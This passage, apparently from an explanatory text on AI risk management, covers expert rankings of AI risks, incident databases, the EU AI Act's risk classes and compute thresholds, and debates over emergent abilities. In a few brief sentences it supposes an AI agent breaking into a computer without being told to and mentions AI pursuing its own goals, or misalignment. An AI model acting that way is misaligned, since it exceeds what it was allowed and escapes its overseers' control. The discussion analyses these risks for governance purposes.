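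In risk management terms, a dangerous capability is a source of risk and an attack is an event. Competitive dynamics, another highly ranked category, comes earlier in the causal chain. A race between developers harms people mainly by making another failure more likely, such as the release of an unsafe system. Ranking the three against each other is like the hospital's software team entering "hallucination" and its doctors entering "patient harm" as separate risks.

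According to the survey's supplementary material, the 24 subdomains were designed to be mutually exclusive because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. The list evidently achieves this aim only partly. The repository's makers say that the subdomains are not mutually exclusive, and the survey's main text also acknowledges the overlap between weapons and capabilities.

### The three classes of the International AI Safety Report

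Bengio and colleagues use a much shorter scheme in the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026. They divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of human control over AI systems. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. (The EU's code of practice uses "systemic risk" differently, for four dangers from the most capable models.)

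These classes are closer to the MIT scheme for causes than to its domains. Malicious use corresponds roughly to people causing harm on purpose, and malfunctions to AI systems causing it unintentionally. Hallucination and goal drift are malfunctions, and overreliance fits best under systemic risks because it concerns autonomy. Dangerous capabilities have no class of their own. The same hacking skill could lead to malicious use if a criminal directs it, or to a malfunction if an agent breaks into a computer without being told to.

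Three classes are easy to remember and help to decide who should act, such as police or software engineers. But they are too broad for a risk register. A hospital that listed "malfunctions" as a risk would not know what to test. The 24 subdomains are more useful for checking whether the hospital has missed something, though they lead to more arguments about where each risk belongs.

### Lists of risks and records of incidents

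An organisation could also look at the harm AI has already done. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, sorts incidents into the MIT categories, although it has 23 categories instead of 24, probably because it adopted an earlier version of the list. Software assigned the categories. According to the previous edition of the repository, AI had caused or nearly caused harm in over 3,000 cases.

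Such records can prove that a harm is possible, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. A case enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and makes it public. Leaked diagnoses are therefore more likely to appear than symptoms omitted from a patient's letter. Journalists may also report the first case of a new kind of harm and ignore later ones.

Incident databases also usually omit the number of people exposed. If a database held 50 incidents with chatbots and five with hiring software, this would not mean chatbots were ten times as dangerous, since far more people use them. Nor can these databases include a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

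Developers who document their own models are likely to list faults they can test for, such as biased or unsafe outputs, and to overlook harm that depends on what people later do with the model, such as fraud. Fraud is more likely to appear in incident records, because its victims often know about the loss. A register based only on developers' documents would therefore tend to underrate fraud, and using only incident records would tend to underrate bias.

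### How the experts made their estimates

The repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity, so the order of its categories is not a ranking. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method to produce one. Experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see how the others answered and why. The study ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

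The experts chose the categories they had relevant knowledge of and estimated severity only for those. Each category had between 34 raters (environmental harm) and 163 (lack of transparency). For each category, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how probable they judged each level to be in the next five years. Twenty points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of harm at that level.

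The researchers defined the levels for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
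| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

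Each expert did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 categories and chose up to three that concerned them most.

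### How the order depends on the measure

The researchers combined each set of points into a mean severity between 1 and 5. Suppose one expert gives a risk 10 points for minor harm, 40 for substantial, 40 for severe and 10 for catastrophic. The mean is (10 × 2 + 40 × 3 + 40 × 4 + 10 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.5. A second expert who gives 10, 10, 25, 30 and 25 points, from negligible to catastrophic, has the same mean but thinks a catastrophe is two and a half times as likely.

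If we count each level at its smallest loss, the first expert expects a loss of about $10 billion and the second about $25 billion, nearly all of it from the catastrophic level. Mean severity hides this difference because it counts the step from 4 to 5 the same as the step from 1 to 2. The hospital's risk matrix had the same weakness.

The table gives the five categories with the highest mean severity. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

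| Category | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
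| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% | Outside the top five |

Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tie on mean severity, but the first two differ by about five percentage points in their chance of catastrophe. Their confidence intervals overlap, so this gap is uncertain. False information falls further, from fifth by mean severity to seventh or lower by chance of catastrophe, because governance failure (about 14%) and AI misalignment (about 17%) overtake it. Misalignment is the study's short name for AI pursuing its own goals, the category nearest to goal drift. False information, which includes hallucination, therefore ranks above misalignment by average harm but below it by chance of catastrophe.

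Mitigations change the order again. Competitive dynamics loses about ten percentage points and falls to 7%, while environmental harm remains at 12%, level with weapons and dangerous capabilities. This resembles the choice between ranking risks before safeguards and ranking the residual risks. To explain the large reductions, Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may consider some risks easier to treat or think that treatment has already begun, or that the highest estimates may have had more room to fall. The researchers kept the description of mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

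The question about top concerns produced a third ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by power centralisation, disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Overreliance was eighth, although it was only 20th by mean severity. This may be partly because all the experts could choose it, including those who had not rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture. That seems plausible, because none of the ten areas of harm covers lost skills or emotional dependence. The nurse who no longer checks doses would register on the scale only after a patient was harmed.

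Only about a quarter of the experts chose even the leading concern, and the way the list divides topics affected the votes. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality, for example, are closely related. If nobody chose both, a combined category would have received votes from 43.7% of the experts, far more than weapons. If everyone who chose one also chose the other, it would have received about 22%. Combining weapons with dangerous capabilities would also raise the total for weapons. The hospital had the same problem when it split goal drift into two entries.

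Counting how often the literature mentions a risk cannot replace these judgements. Competitive dynamics and loss of consensus reality each made up only 1% of the entries in the repository's previous edition, but competitive dynamics ties for first place in mean severity, and loss of consensus reality is among the five most common concerns.

### One scale for deaths, money and rights

The experts needed one scale to compare 24 very different risks, but the harms it groups at the same level are hard to defend as equivalent. A leak of two million patients' records and a disaster that kills half a million people both count as "severe". The financial thresholds are also inconsistent with those for deaths. Level 3 begins at one casualty or $1 million, while level 5 begins at one million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death, a tenth as much.

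Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match, and say that an authoritarian regime nobody could remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say they needed some scale and adapted the best ones they could find. They tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they completed the survey, and they recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on better levels. This is a fair reply for a first attempt, but a risk's position still depends partly on which kind of harm the experts had in mind.

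That test led the researchers to raise the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey more demanding.

The higher threshold did not fully solve the problem. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, and in anonymous comments on fraud and on cyberattacks, experts claimed that current losses already exceed that. By this reasoning, a catastrophe made up of many ordinary crimes has practically begun. Another expert may have reserved the word "catastrophe" for a single event that kills millions, but both experts' points go into the same average.

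The comparison with a world without AI was also unclear. One expert asked whether harm meant all the damage or only the damage AI adds. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then wait longer for transplants or die waiting. The harm looks smaller if the alternative is a more accurate blood test that the same patients could not afford. An expert who counts all the damage will give higher scores than one who counts only what AI adds, even if they agree on all the facts.

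AI welfare is the clearest example of the rating scale determining a risk's rank. None of the ten areas of harm covers suffering by AI systems, so the experts had nowhere to record it. The researchers left AI welfare out of their charts and warn that its low ratings do not mean it is unimportant.

### Who the experts were

The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. About 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America, and nine participants worked at frontier AI companies.

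Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts. The experts also chose which categories to rate, which was a second form of self-selection. Someone who thinks multi-agent risks are exaggerated is less likely to have become an expert in them. Because different people rated different categories, a gap of 0.05 between false information and dangerous capabilities could reflect differences between the raters as much as differences between the risks. The 12% estimate for environmental harm comes from the smallest group of raters.

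The study also has possible conflicts of interest. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed its design, and many of the experts are also named as authors. The researchers say the bank did not influence the results. They collected the experts' answers anonymously and reported only totals, and they excluded anyone with competing interests from the design and analysis.

### What "18 of 24" means

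The most prominent finding on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risk categories carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five remain above 10% and all 24 are at 5% or more.

The risks are not independent, since one AI-assisted pandemic could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, governance failure and competitive dynamics at once. The figures therefore can't be combined as if 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would make the chance of at least one 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not estimate the combined chance and that their results do not imply a high one. They also describe 10% as a convenient reference point, and small changes in the scale could move a category above or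 below it.

Forecasters with a record of accurate predictions tend to give much lower figures for extreme outcomes than specialists do. In earlier tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments used stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues reply that the panel's judgements agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. But the platform question they cite also concerns a different event, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and a factor of ten is a large gap here, equal to the difference between a 10% chance and a 1% chance.

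The researchers had good reason to ask specialists, since a general forecaster may know little about subjects such as security flaws in AI systems, but specialists' probabilities may be less accurate. The researchers describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe and do not claim to have measured how often such events occur. This makes it harder to support their conclusion that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The examples they cite come from American dam safety, where engineers can inspect the structure and study earlier failures. Nobody has comparable evidence for a catastrophe from power centralisation or misaligned AI.

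If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking would stay the same. But any exaggeration is probably uneven, because fraud and cybercrime have a record of past losses that can limit the estimates, while misalignment and dangerous capabilities have almost none. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about the risks without such a record, and they think their method can reveal this disagreement but not resolve it.

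### From a global ranking to one organisation

The survey's results by sector are more relevant to the hospital than the overall ranking, which is a poor guide because the hospital can do little about competition between AI developers. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, to discrimination, and to overreliance and unsafe use. Three of the hospital's five risks are on that list, including the one that ranked 20th by mean severity.

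The experts also judged that the people most exposed to AI risks are usually not those most responsible for addressing them. They considered users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One participant objected that deployers control what happens to personal data, because they decide what to collect, how long to keep it and which supplier to use. That argument is strong for the hospital's privacy risk, because the hospital can stop sending whole patient records to the model even though it cannot retrain it.

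The survey did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost. Saeri and colleagues point out that a moderate risk with an easy remedy may need a different response from a catastrophic one that nobody knows how to reduce. A hospital choosing between software that checks medicines and more time for doctors to read drafts would still have to find out for itself how well each works and what it costs.

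## How the EU AI Act sorts systems and models by risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into classes and attaches legal duties to each class. A company that sells AI in the EU therefore has less freedom than the hospital, which could choose its own categories and change its own scores. A system's class depends mainly on what it is for. The legislators ranked whole types of use in advance, so nobody has to estimate a likelihood or severity for the individual product.

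One advantage over a risk matrix is that two companies with the same product should arrive at the same class, however cautious or careless they are. But this approach doesn't work for models with no specific intended use, so the legislators added a second scheme for them.

### Four classes of use

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page that summarises the law, describes four levels of risk.

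| Class | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in schools; untargeted scraping of facial images | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High-risk | CV-sorting software; exam scoring; credit scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | The system must meet requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight |
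| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No duties specific to this class |

The classes can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also identify itself as AI. The same software can also change class depending on its use. If a call centre uses software to detect anger in customers' voices, the system is high-risk and the centre must inform the callers. Using the same software on its own staff is illegal, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The error rate may be the same in both cases, but employees are in a weaker position to object.

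### The two tests for a high-risk system

Article 6 of the Act contains two tests. Under the product test, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The product must also require a safety assessment by an outside body. Under the use test, a system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas:

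- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Drafting discharge summaries is not on that list, so in an EU hospital the discharge assistant would count as high-risk only if it met the product test, even though the hospital's committee can imagine it causing several deaths.

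Both tests depend on the purpose that the "provider", the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market, intends for the system. The provider may be the model's developer or a software company that builds on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) identify that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

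Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could qualify, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" could not, because it makes a judgement that may affect the decision. A system that profiles people, for instance by predicting their performance at work, can never qualify.

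Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk class. This is sensible because reviewers may rely too heavily on the system, and a recruiter who approves every suggested ranking gives applicants little protection.

The exemption does not include a separate check for harm. A tool that removes duplicate job applications may well qualify, but if it merges the files of two applicants with the same name, one of them could lose the chance of a job.

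### What the legislators added for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered systems with a specific use, which general-purpose models lack. If the law classified these models by their riskiest possible use, nearly all of them would be high-risk. If it relied on the developer's stated purpose, developers could leave most of the compliance work to their customers, who cannot inspect how the models were trained. Ziosi and colleagues find a similar mismatch in technical standards for AI risk management, most of which address narrow systems.

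The Council and the European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

Developers of all such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model belongs to the higher class of models with "systemic risk". Models in this class have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

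Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as the model's test results and number of users. Developers of models in this class must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

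### One model in two products

Suppose a developer trains a model with 250 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 250 billion × 20 trillion = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties, however its customers use the model.

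A software company uses the model in a tool that ranks job applicants. Annex III covers recruitment, and ranking people by their suitability is a form of profiling, so the tool is high-risk and cannot use the exemption. The software company, as the provider, must meet most of the requirements. An employer that buys the tool is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning a competent person to oversee it. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

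A retailer uses the same model in a customer-service bot, where its main duty is transparency. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, the bot needs a notice at the start of the conversation, but a tool that only helps a human agent who gives the final answer does not. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that a label tells people how content was made but not whether it is true. A retailer that shows the notice has met its duty to disclose the AI even if the bot invents a refund policy.

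The duties can move to another company when somebody changes the product.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The retailer starts using its bot to score job applicants | The retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| An employer sells the recruitment tool under its own name | The employer takes on a provider's duties |
| The retailer fine-tunes the model on its product catalogue and keeps the same use | The bot stays in the transparency class |
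| A company retrains the model with more than a third of the original computing effort | The company also becomes the provider of a general-purpose model |

The change of use in the first row may leave the retailer responsible for a system it does not fully understand. Under the Act, the bot's original supplier normally has to help the new provider, but does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly ruled out turning the bot into a high-risk system.

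The one-third figure in the last row comes from separate Commission guidelines of July 2025 and is only indicative. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, usually takes far less computation than that. If the retailer used 100 million tokens, it would need about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/200,000 of the original total. But a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company could make the model considerably more dangerous without becoming responsible for it as a model provider.

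### Strategic misclassification

Providers classify their own systems, and complying with the high-risk rules is expensive. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites 2021 research for the Commission that put the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees and one product. Some providers will therefore be tempted to describe or design a system so that it falls into a less strict class, a practice known as strategic misclassification.

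A supplier might sell a "productivity assistant" whose terms of service forbid its use in recruitment, while its promotional video shows a manager using it to shortlist applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the assistant would be high-risk despite the disclaimer. A product would also be high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any purpose without consistently excluding high-risk uses, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. This strict reading could make many ordinary office assistants high-risk unless their providers rewrite their sales materials.

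The supplier could also split the recruitment tool into three modules, one to extract qualifications, one to compare them with the job description and one to sort the results. Each module might seem to perform only a narrow task, but the European Commission would assess them as one system if their combined output influenced the hiring decision. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

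These rules make evasion harder, but an authority still has to discover that a description is misleading. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Even an authority that finds a wrong classification may struggle to show that the error was deliberate, because companies also make honest mistakes.

### How often the class is unclear

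The best-known early evidence comes from *AI Act* (2023), a study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. The study used drafts of the Act from 2021 and 2022 to classify 106 AI systems for company functions such as marketing, purchasing and human resources.

| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
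| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Between 18% and 58% of the systems were high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The share of unclear cases varied by business function. Seven of the ten systems for accounting and finance were unclear, while nine of the ten for human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk.

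Several of the problems came from undefined terms. For example, the researchers could not tell whether a company acts "on behalf of" the police when it looks for money laundering because the law requires it. The draft guidelines clarified this three years later with the example of an accounting firm, which acts on its own behalf and so falls outside the law-enforcement category.

The 40% figure is a poor estimate of today's uncertainty because the study predates the final text and did not account for the Article 6(3) exemption. Some systems were also unclear because their public descriptions lacked detail that their providers could have supplied. appliedAI reported that, in discussions with EU institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to end up in the lower-risk class.

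The appliedAI Institute later applied the final Act to 628 German AI startups, using a language model to make the first classification and people to review it. It could not classify 69 (11%). Of the remaining 559, 142 were high-risk (25%), 147 had transparency duties (26%) and 270 were low-risk (48%). The drop in the unclassified share, from 40% in the earlier study to 11%, is encouraging, but the two studies used different samples and methods. The later study finished before the draft guidelines appeared and again left out the exemption, so some of its high-risk startups may belong in a lower class.

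The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% does not hold for German startups, but the startup figure alone does not show that the Commission was wrong. The Commission estimated the share of AI applications that are high-risk, while the institute classified startups, which had about four applications each, by their riskiest one. If each application independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, a startup with four would have a 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%, chance of having at least one high-risk application. The true share of applications is probably higher than 7%, because a startup's products tend to resemble one another.

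Both studies relied on outsiders reading descriptions of systems. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) instead asked 78 practitioners at one large company to classify their own systems with an online questionnaire. In the main phase, 21 of 67 participants had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the product test, which requires knowledge of some 20 other EU laws. In the earlier phase, people whose systems had many functions or were still in development often struggled to choose a class. Evidently, people can find even their own systems hard to classify. The study focused on where people had trouble, so it provides little evidence of how often they answered correctly, and it excluded the separate rules for general-purpose models.

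### The Code of Practice

The systemic-risk duties are broad, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* offers a voluntary way to meet them. Its safety chapter requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Goal drift would come under loss of control if it were severe enough.

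The developer must then look for other systemic risks by listing possible dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and analysing their characteristics and sources. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the characteristics that the Code uses to select risks. They include a link to advanced capabilities, a significant impact, speed, a tendency to cascade, harm that is difficult to reverse, and asymmetry, meaning that a few people or events can cause great damage.

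These criteria leave room for disagreement. Suppose thousands of employers use recruitment tools built on the same model, and the tools all give lower scores to people who took time off to care for a relative. The effect is large, and hard to reverse for someone who cannot find work. But much simpler software can make the same mistake, so the bias is only weakly linked to advanced capabilities. One developer might include it as a systemic risk, while another might leave it to the providers of the tools.

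The developer also sets acceptance criteria for each specified risk. It defines measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer explains which tiers it would accept and with what safeguards, and adds a safety margin because tests can be wrong. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced that risk.

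The weakness is that each developer sets its own criteria, much as it sets its own capability thresholds. The Code contains no common limit like the one in aviation, so two developers with equally capable models could reach different decisions. But a common limit would be hard to justify when nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The Commission's AI Office can at least examine the criteria and challenge weak ones.

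The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A hospital's risk register usually names only an owner, who may be reluctant to report that a safeguard has failed.

### Training compute as a proxy for risk

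A developer can estimate the amount of computation, or "compute", before training begins. It can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and the results are hard to predict. Unlike intended purpose, compute doesn't depend on how the developer describes the model in its sales materials. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so the compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models need a closer look.

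The compute needed for a given level of ability changes over time, though. Suppose better methods halve it each year. After two years, a developer could match the ability of the 3 × 10²⁵ model with 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The new model would fall below the threshold, so the presumption would not apply to it.

The count also leaves out inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem often improves the results without further training, and a deployer can do this after the developer has classified the model. Small specialised models are another gap, since a model trained only on biological data might be dangerous in that field with far less training compute.

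The Commission can change the threshold, but these problems call for opposite changes. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models will exceed 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate individual models, which helps with the first problem if it learns about them in time, and developers can contest the presumption, which helps with the second.

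The threshold is therefore defensible as a trigger for further assessment, but it would be a bad way to rank models, because a model trained with three times as much compute is not three times as dangerous.

### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added a prohibition. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new timetable, which the table combines with the earlier dates.

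| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
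| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Following the Code of Practice does not create this presumption, and the Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

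The classification guidelines are also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission released only a draft on 19 May, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

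A high-risk system is generally exempt from the delayed requirements if it reaches the market before they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could avoid requirements that would apply to an identical tool launched a month later. If the provider then replaced the model inside the older tool, it would have to decide whether that was a significant change in design.

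## Predicting what a larger model will be able to do

Most of the serious risks depend on what a model will be able to do, and training compute is only a proxy for that. A developer that wants to rank these risks before training a model has to forecast its abilities from smaller models.

Developers can fairly reliably forecast a larger model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a text. As they add parameters, data and compute, loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. But a low loss matters little in itself, and researchers disagree about whether useful and dangerous abilities, such as arithmetic or hacking, improve just as smoothly or sometimes appear without warning.

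### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In a typical case, the smaller models in a series do no better than guessing, and beyond a certain size the score rises well above that. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

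| Ability | Where it first appeared | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | OpenAI's GPT-3, at 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10²² |
| Solving maths problems better by writing out the steps first (chain-of-thought prompting) | Google's LaMDA, at 68 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | Several model families, at 70 to 280 billion parameters | 3 to 5 × 10²³ |
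| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Experts can misjudge why a model fails at a task. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM later succeeded without the major changes they had proposed, mainly because Google used more compute. A developer could be making the same mistake if it leaves a risk out of its register because it believes that type of model lacks the necessary capability.

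Wei and colleagues also warned that the size at which an ability appears can change. For example, one team found that training on written instructions helped only models with about 100 billion parameters, but another team soon produced similar behaviour in much smaller models. A model's small size is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

### How the metric can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

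| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per token rises by about a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the share of correct answers rises more than eightfold. On a graph of the last column, the model would seem to learn the task suddenly.

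Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At an accuracy of 0.50 per token, the model gets about one answer in 1,000 completely right, so about nine times out of ten it would get every question wrong on a 100-question test and seem to have no ability, even though it has a little.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. When they went back to strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

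They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified there appeared under two metrics, both of which give full credit or none. This would be stronger evidence if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those metrics, since a common metric would account for many of the jumps anyway. Their test on LaMDA is more convincing because they changed only the scoring, not the model or the tasks. The jumps disappeared when they gave credit for the probability that LaMDA assigned to the right answer.

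Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models even while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not predict from this when the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes are not really independent, and said that their results do not rule out real emergent abilities.

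### Why the user still needs the whole answer

A smoother metric describes the model better, but it does not change what people can do with the model. A discharge letter that lists one of ten medicines incorrectly can still harm the patient, and an attack with ten essential steps fails if one of them is wrong. The last column of the table matters most to the doctor and the attacker, and it does rise steeply.

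*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under one metric and gradual under another. For risk management, it is more useful to ask whether anyone could have predicted the ability. A developer can allow for a sharp rise it expects when ranking risks, but even a gradual improvement can surprise it if nobody was measuring that ability.

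In principle, a developer could forecast a model's accuracy per token and then calculate the share of answers that will be entirely correct. But a small error in the forecast compounds over the length of the answer. Suppose the developer predicts an accuracy of 0.99 per token for answers of 100 tokens, which gives 37% of answers correct. If the true accuracy is 0.995, the share is 61%.

The number of attempts matters too. At 0.80 per token, a single ten-token answer is right only 11% of the time. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts, and can tell which one worked, has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The hospital has to get each letter right the first time. A strict score from a single attempt can therefore understate the danger, because a model that is too unreliable for the hospital could already be good enough for the attacker.

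### Jumps that remain when the metric changes

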